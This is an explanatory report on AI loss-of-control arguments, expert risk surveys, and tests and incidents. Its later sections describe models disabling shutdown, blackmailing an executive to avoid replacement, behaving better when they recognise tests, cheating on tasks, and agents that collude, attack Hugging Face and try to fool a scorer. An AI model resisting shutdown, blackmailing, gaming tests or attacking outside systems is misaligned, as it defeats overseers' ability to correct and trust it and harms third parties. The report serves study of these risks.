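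Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little influence over the economy. In the absolute case, which is more extreme, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### From one firm's purchasing to a whole sector

Suppose a chain of bakeries spends 30% of its revenue on ingredients and keeps 5% as profit. An AI agent can buy the same ingredients for 4% less, which saves 1.2% of revenue. Half of that saving comes from offers that last only a few minutes, so the chain loses that half if a person has to approve every order. Competitors that let the agent buy without approval cut their bread prices by the full 1.2%, and everyone else has to match them.

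| How the chain buys | Profit before the price cut | Profit after the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the buying | 5.0% of revenue | About 3.8% |
| The agent proposes and a person approves | 5.6% | About 4.4% |
| The agent buys on its own | 6.2% | About 5.0% |

Customers get cheaper bread, but full delegation leaves the chain no more profitable than it was before anyone had an agent. If the chain refuses to delegate, it loses nearly a quarter of its profit.

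When most bakeries buy this way, flour mills have good reason to sell the same way. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who expected companies to prefer dealing with other fully automated companies because the deals go through faster. Mills would lay off their sales staff, and fewer young people would train as buyers because the job seemed about to disappear. Mills might blend flour to score well with the buying agents, as breeders had produced tomatoes to suit the harvester. After ten years, the chain could still switch off its agent in a second, but nobody on its staff would know the suppliers, and few mills would have anyone to take an order by phone.

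That would be a real but limited loss of control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The chain no longer chooses its mills, but it still decides to bake bread because people want to eat it. For people in general to lose control, they would also have to lose the income that buys the bread and the political power to replace that income. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives much less evidence for this step than for the competitive pressure on firms.

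*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, puts people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Governments could intervene at each stage, for instance by limiting how companies use AI or by making sure people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they depend on the assumption, stated or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. A pause of ten or twenty years would give voters and governments more time to notice what was happening.

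### The case for ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product from it and getting people to adopt that product. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention, but the other stages take time. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and changed how they organised the work.

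Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer. Adoption can also look faster than it is when measured by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

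Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can't review every decision for long. She either starts approving them without checking or loses business to a competitor that skips the step. But they list many forms of control between reviewing every decision and reviewing none. The bakery chain could give its agent access to only a week's budget, stop orders automatically if spending doubles, and audit a sample of purchases every month. Stock exchanges adopted similar automatic stops after the "flash crash" of 2010. With these controls, the chain would keep nearly all of the 1.2% saving, so it would largely avoid the choice between profit and control shown in the table.

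This is a strong answer to the danger that an agent will waste the chain's money, but a weaker answer to dependence, because people can forget how to buy flour even when the agent has a spending limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, which would preserve some of that knowledge. They expect this mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

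When competition does reward carelessness, they expect regulators to step in, as they did with food, mining and aviation. Driverless cars are their best recent case, because Cruise lost its licence while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They admit that social media went differently, since social harms are much harder to trace to a particular product than injuries are to a car. Gradual disempowerment would resemble social media in this respect, because no inspector could trace people's loss of influence to a particular purchase.

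They also leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest because commanders fear that an enemy's machines will react faster than humans can approve a response. They take some gradual harms seriously, including concentrated power and weakened democracy, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues partly about whether such harms would stop at some point or keep reinforcing one another.

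### Replies and common ground

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI itself improves quickly, so a disappointing or spectacular model shouldn't change a reader's mind. That makes their view hard to test with AI benchmarks, though rapid adoption in work with serious consequences would count against it. They also claim that people can control AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

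Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was surprised that they had hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. They replied that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has long existed. But an AI that learned and adapted as well as the best people could also get better at the slow work of reorganising companies, so at least some of those obstacles would shrink as AI improved.

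Other replies question how much the label "normal" rules out. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chief executives might defer even high-level strategy to a collection of narrow AI tools, without anything close to AGI. People could then give up a great deal of control while the technology still looked normal. In the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

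*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what writers from both sides agree on. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, without finding any. They all expect AI to be a normal technology until there is *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result won't be normal. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They think no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.

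Part of that agreement may not have lasted. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That is a narrower milestone than strong AGI, but in *AI 2027* strong AGI follows it within months.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can misuse AI without first reorganising a company. They also concede that the US government has been bad at the ordinary policymaking their approach depends on. It had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and independent audits. They conclude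 that the government should get better at normal policymaking rather than rely on emergency powers, but ordinary institutions can't keep control of AI if they don't act.

### How far companies have delegated

By late 2026, AI companies had delegated tasks to AI much faster than they had delegated authority. AI wrote most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, but engineers still approved it at Google. OpenAI's agents still needed help with many research tasks, and AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers. This doesn't fit a simple version of the argument, in which competition quickly removes people from every decision.

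However, approval is weak evidence of control. If a team reviews ten times as much code in the same number of hours, each line gets a tenth of the attention. The companies' code figures don't measure how much attention each line gets. The companies could test their reviewers by planting known faults in the code and measuring what share they catch each year. A falling share would mean that reviewers were increasingly rubber-stamping code, which both sides warn about.

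Waymo has delegated more authority than the software companies, because its remote advisers help only when a car sends a request. This arrangement is close to the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It works well on ordinary days but failed during the San Francisco power cut.

The speed at which programmers have adopted AI is some evidence against their view. AI went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about fifteen months, whereas electrification took decades. When they wrote their essay, they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in work with serious consequences, and writing software that billions of people use seems to be such work. But programmers can test code before releasing it, and an AI company has unusual reasons to adopt its own product.

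Adoption elsewhere has been much slower, and Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP. Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk but accepts their account of the labour market. He points to unemployment below 5% and rising employment and wages in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Those figures count against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but only weakly against gradual disempowerment. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Healthy wages in 2026 fit that model and the slow-adoption view equally well.

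### What each side expects next

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates for their scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025. They still disagree about what will happen as companies delegate more:

| What to watch | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep strict human oversight | They lose ground to firms that drop it | Well-controlled AI is better business, though approving every step isn't |
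| Human work | It earns a shrinking share of national income | It shifts towards specifying tasks and supervising AI |
| Regulation | AI companies use their growing wealth to weaken it | It stops careless competition, one sector at a time |

*AI 2027* predicts that the world will change radically within about a decade, mostly after AI has automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If AI companies automate their own research and the rest of the economy still changes only gradually over the following five years, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

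Wages and employment are late signs of lost control, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring delegation directly. Statisticians could track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A company can also test its own dependence. The bakery chain could switch off its purchasing agent once a year and record how long the staff take to get flour from the mills. If that takes a day in the first year and nine days in the fifth, the chain is losing control of its purchasing, even if its profits are rising and it hasn't laid anyone off.

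## Experts' probability estimates that control will be lost

Many experts have estimated the probability that people will lose control of AI. The estimates range from well under 1% to 80%, partly because the questions differ. Some are about control over everyday decisions, some are about permanent disempowerment, and others are only about deaths.

### Control over everyday decisions

In summer 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology specialists whether, by 2035, companies would design AI systems so that people could "easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes, according to Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023).

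Someone who answered "no" may still expect people to have some control, just not easy control. A bakery owner who can correct her payroll program only by phoning the company that made it is in that position. The answer also depends on what companies choose to build. Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, thought engineers could well give people a meaningful veto over AI decisions by 2035, but doubted that the makers and buyers of these systems would want one. The "yes" answers are also hard to interpret. Elon University describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that users will have easy control, so some of them may have been hoping rather than predicting.

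The pessimists' most common reason was that the companies and governments behind these systems gain little by giving users more control. Others thought people would give up control for convenience, or find the systems too complicated to direct. Paul Jones, an information scientist, noted that anyone can override a search engine's defaults but hardly anyone does. Optimists expected customers to demand control, and new laws and habits to develop as they had for earlier technologies. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade governments would require human oversight and shut down systems that lacked it.

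Many of the pessimists feared other people more than machines. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design, argues that people who already hold power are more likely to take over AI than AI is to take control by itself. The 56% therefore fits the argument about gradual loss of control better than the one about machines that resist shutdown.

The 56% describes only the 540 people who answered, because Elon University and Pew did not draw a random sample. They invited thousands of people they considered experts, and those who had the time and wanted to comment replied. To draw a random sample, researchers start with a list of the whole group and let chance decide whom to ask, so they can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the group's real opinion. A random sample of 540 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points,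 and the pessimists would have a clear majority. Nobody can calculate a margin for this canvass. The university's announcement, *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, calls it "nonscientific".

### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each of them one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

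| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

The question about human inability to control AI drew the highest estimates, although it covers fewer disasters than the general question. For example, if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a virus that killed everyone, AI advances would have contributed to extinction without anyone losing control of the AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be due to chance.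 But the estimates for loss of control should have been lower, unless researchers thought it accounted for almost all of the danger. The word "control" may have raised the estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind.

AI Impacts defends its method partly by noting that all four versions of the question got similar answers. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one version, but it also suggests that many respondents had a general level of worry and gave roughly the same number whatever the question covered.

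Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. Across the three direct questions, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

Most of the median's doubling in a year comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%. Across the three direct questions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and passing half moved the median from 5% to 10%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, taken in 2019, found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI.

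The AI Impacts question covers both human extinction and a future in which everyone survives but nobody has any say. People often leave out the second outcome when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the median view as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". AI Impacts did not ask respondents how they divided their estimates between the two outcomes.

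### Estimates that count deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
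| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but individual estimates differed far more than the two medians did. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero and the most extreme 5% at each end, estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Tournament participants also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters.

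In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same question to LEAP, its standing panel, but asked for separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
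| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% forecast applies only if progress is rapid, and the 2% forecast only if it is slow. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Panelists on both sides thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

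Superforecasters think AI is likely to cause serious harm. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power company could have such an accident and switch off the faulty system the same afternoon, so this estimate is weak evidence about the chance of a lasting loss of control.

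None of these questions covers people who stay alive but lose their influence, though LEAP's question about democracy comes closer. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Panelists who gave higher figures expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Most citizens of those countries would then lose control of their government, but a few people would still control the AI.

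### Carlsmith's six steps

Most respondents give a single probability without explaining how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead breaks the argument about power-seeking AI into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
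|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
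| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step is a value judgement, since someone could think a world run by machines would be good. The estimate for disempowerment itself is 5.4%.

The 65% in the first step is the probability that such AI will exist by 2070. Anyone now certain of this can replace it with 100%, which raises the total to about 8%. That calculation keeps the other steps' probabilities the same, which may be wrong. If the AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2065, researchers will have much less time to learn how to build systems that don't seek power, so the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth steps should probably rise too.

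Carlsmith's 40% for the third step roughly matches other researchers' views on power-seeking. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each step can produce an increase this large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Nobody can estimate the chance that future machines will seek power to within ten points, so his original estimate could easily have been 2% or 12%.

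Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that multiplying many steps lowers the final estimate, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100%. Someone who cautiously gives each of ten near-certain steps 85% ends up with 20%. People also find it hard, when judging a later step, to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, to which he gives 40%, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Warnings and safeguards must have failed by then, so 40% may be too low. But a disaster of that size might persuade governments to shut such systems down, in which case 40% would be too high.

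The bias can also work in the other direction. Suppose that keeping control requires six things to go right, such as companies testing properly and governments agreeing on limits, and each has an 80% chance given the others. The chance of keeping control is then 26%. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report filled in their own numbers, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The reviewers didn't agree, but readers could see which step each one disputed.

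### What researchers worry about most

A survey of over 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict these estimates. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk and another 4% alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

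The 3% measures researchers' priorities, not their probability estimates, because the survey did not ask how likely anything was. Someone may think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about deepfakes, which are certain to do harm this year. The answers were also split among about fifty categories, so no worry was likely to get a large share, and the most common one got less than 11%. The figure could be 3% whether the median researcher put the risk at 0.1% or 10%.

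In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Yet only 43 to 46% of the same respondents thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for false information. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 found a similar pattern. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. But as the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as concentrated power, both ahead of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

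O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts' method treats researchers as people with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The criticism is fair when a headline gives only the median, but the full results show the division. About half of respondents gave a probability below 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or above.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, looks more alarming than any of these surveys. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. They put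 the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and self-copying. Even with practical safety measures, five of the risks stayed above 10%.

The bar for "catastrophe" is much lower here. Saeri and colleagues' examples include more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy, and more than $100 billion in damage. A single severe hurricane can do that much damage. The dangerous capabilities category also covers criminals who misuse an AI that works as they intend, so the 21.5% isn't an estimate of loss of control.

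The Delphi figures are still hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Combining two of the LEAP experts' answers gives only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (0.62 × 0.25). If the Delphi panel's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but it can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Harms to democracy and privacy may explain part of the difference, since LEAP doesn't count them. The form of the question may also contribute, because the Delphi experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, and people asked to do that tend to leave a little on every level. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

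### Warnings in autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several other researchers publicly gave estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* covers Geoffrey Hinton's reply to the BBC that week. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher figures from two other researchers. In November, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors gave the highest estimates.

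| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown | 70%, reportedly |
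| Three professors at Chalmers | Extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future | 2050 | 60 to 80% |

These estimates can't be averaged because their deadlines, conditions and events all differ. Small changes in how they are reported also matter. Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article changes this to "this decade", which shortens the period to about four years. Respondents to the Nordic poll were also much more divided than its highest answers suggest. Some thought the evidence for an AI catastrophe was very weak, and others said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

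Paul Christiano now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, irreversibly and with catastrophic results, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His statement is about losing control and could be true even if nobody died. He gave no percentage, and "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than thirty countries support, doesn't give a probability either. Its February 2026 edition found that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests might miss a dangerous ability. On likelihood, the report said only that experts disagree widely, which accurately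 describes the surveys.

### What may distort the numbers

The figure of 10% appears so often that some people may be repeating it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each, and their answers clustered around 10%. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce published polls from their training data, and people read the same polls. Hinton also started from a given number, since he was judging whether 10% was reasonable in the same week that Hubinger's post made it famous. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

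The way people write down small probabilities affects their estimates even more. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute has described an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction. Those who typed a percentage gave a median of a few per cent. Those who saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median below one in a million. AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, but they may have no more practice at telling 1% from 0.01%, and a respondent who types 5% may mean only that the danger is small but real.

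It is unclear how much self-selection distorts the results. Sceptics may refuse to answer, as the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich did when he read AI Impacts' 2023 questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that such questions encourage the idea of an existential threat. About 90% of those invited to the 2024 round did not reply. If only 30% of these non-respondents would have put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 32%, compared with 51% among respondents, and the median would fall below 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower response rate, 7.6%, so self-selection could also have distorted their 3% figure.

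Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. She is right that even humanity's survival would hardly show who had judged the risk well. If humanity survives until 2100, a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% will have a Brier score of 0.00001 (lower is better), and an expert who put it at 3% will have a score of 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the expert's estimate was about eight times the superforecaster's.

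Parts of the argument are easier to test. In the same article Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could produce a virus that wiped people out, because making one takes many delicate physical steps in the right order. Researchers can measure how well AI helps people with harmless versions of those steps. If AI fails to help, that route becomes less likely, but others remain possible.

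### What sceptics and the worried disagree about

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023 to find out why careful people give such different estimates. Half were experts worried about AI, and the rest were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute counted extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as a catastrophe, but not an outcome in which AI ruled and people lived comfortably.

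Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants had read each other's arguments and could explain them, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They had broadly similar expectations for the years up to 2030, but disagreed about the decades after that and about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that human extinction was an extraordinary claim, that large changes usually take longer than people expect, and that society would respond to early damage. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, so anybody who expected it to go well needed to explain why.

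The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will harm humanity is therefore about whether it will do so this century.

The institute also asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. To measure a crux, participants stated in advance what they would believe after a yes and after a no. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points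 between the sceptics and the worried group by only about one point. The sceptics could accept that an AI had these abilities and still expect people to contain it, while the worried group could take a negative result to mean that the abilities would arrive later.

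## Tests and incidents that bear on the control predictions

Events have now tested several of researchers' predictions about how AI systems and their developers would behave long before any permanent loss of human control. Nobody can yet check whether forecasts of that loss are correct.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues predicted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals people set them. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. Steve Omohundro had already used the argument now called instrumental convergence to predict that capable systems would resist being stopped.

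Many people also assumed that developers would keep powerful AI isolated. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark listed what the older advice said not to do, including connecting such an AI to the internet. Others expected competition to prevent any pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled rival teams that skip safety precautions to finish first. This prediction seemed to be right in 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause and no leading company stopped.

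The last set of predictions comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked researchers what traits AI systems would have by 2043.

| Prediction | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their stated goals | Borne out |
| Systems resist being stopped | Borne out in some artificial tests; largely untested outside them |
| Developers keep powerful AI isolated | Contradicted |
| Competition prevents any pause | Contradicted for short pauses by single companies; untested for long or joint ones |
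| Traits of AI systems in 2043 | Open, but some systems already show several of them |

### Tests of shutdown, blackmail and cheating

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 still disabled it in 7 of 100 runs.

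Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told the models that accepting the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and reported that some still interfered, in up to 97% of runs in some set-ups. These results fit Omohundro's prediction, but they show only that a model may resist shutdown to finish its current task, and are weak evidence of a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown.

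Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models, each managing email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models almost no other way to avoid replacement, and critics objected that a model might just be continuing a story with an obvious next step.

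One result from the same study complicates that objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it described it as a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, tests will make them look safer than they are. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely both to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them.

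AI agents also cheat in less contrived scenarios. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR study, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. METR also analysed 44 cases of misbehaviour and found deception in about 25 of them. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer inspection.

Test conditions can also make models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. After the incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A rate measured without them is therefore a poor estimate of what customers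 will see. But developers run many agents internally without them, and the worst incident began in that setting.

### What happened at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not give access to the target. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

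Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a shared internal system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

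To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code. Within hours, most of the agents had worked out how to generate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check *how* they had obtained each code. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, not for money. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their codes without attacking anyone.

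Amodei and Olah's prediction fits this case closely. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could break into the target programs, but the agents pursued a passing score and even attacked another company to get it, breaking a rule that was written down but not enforced.

### How investigators inferred the motive

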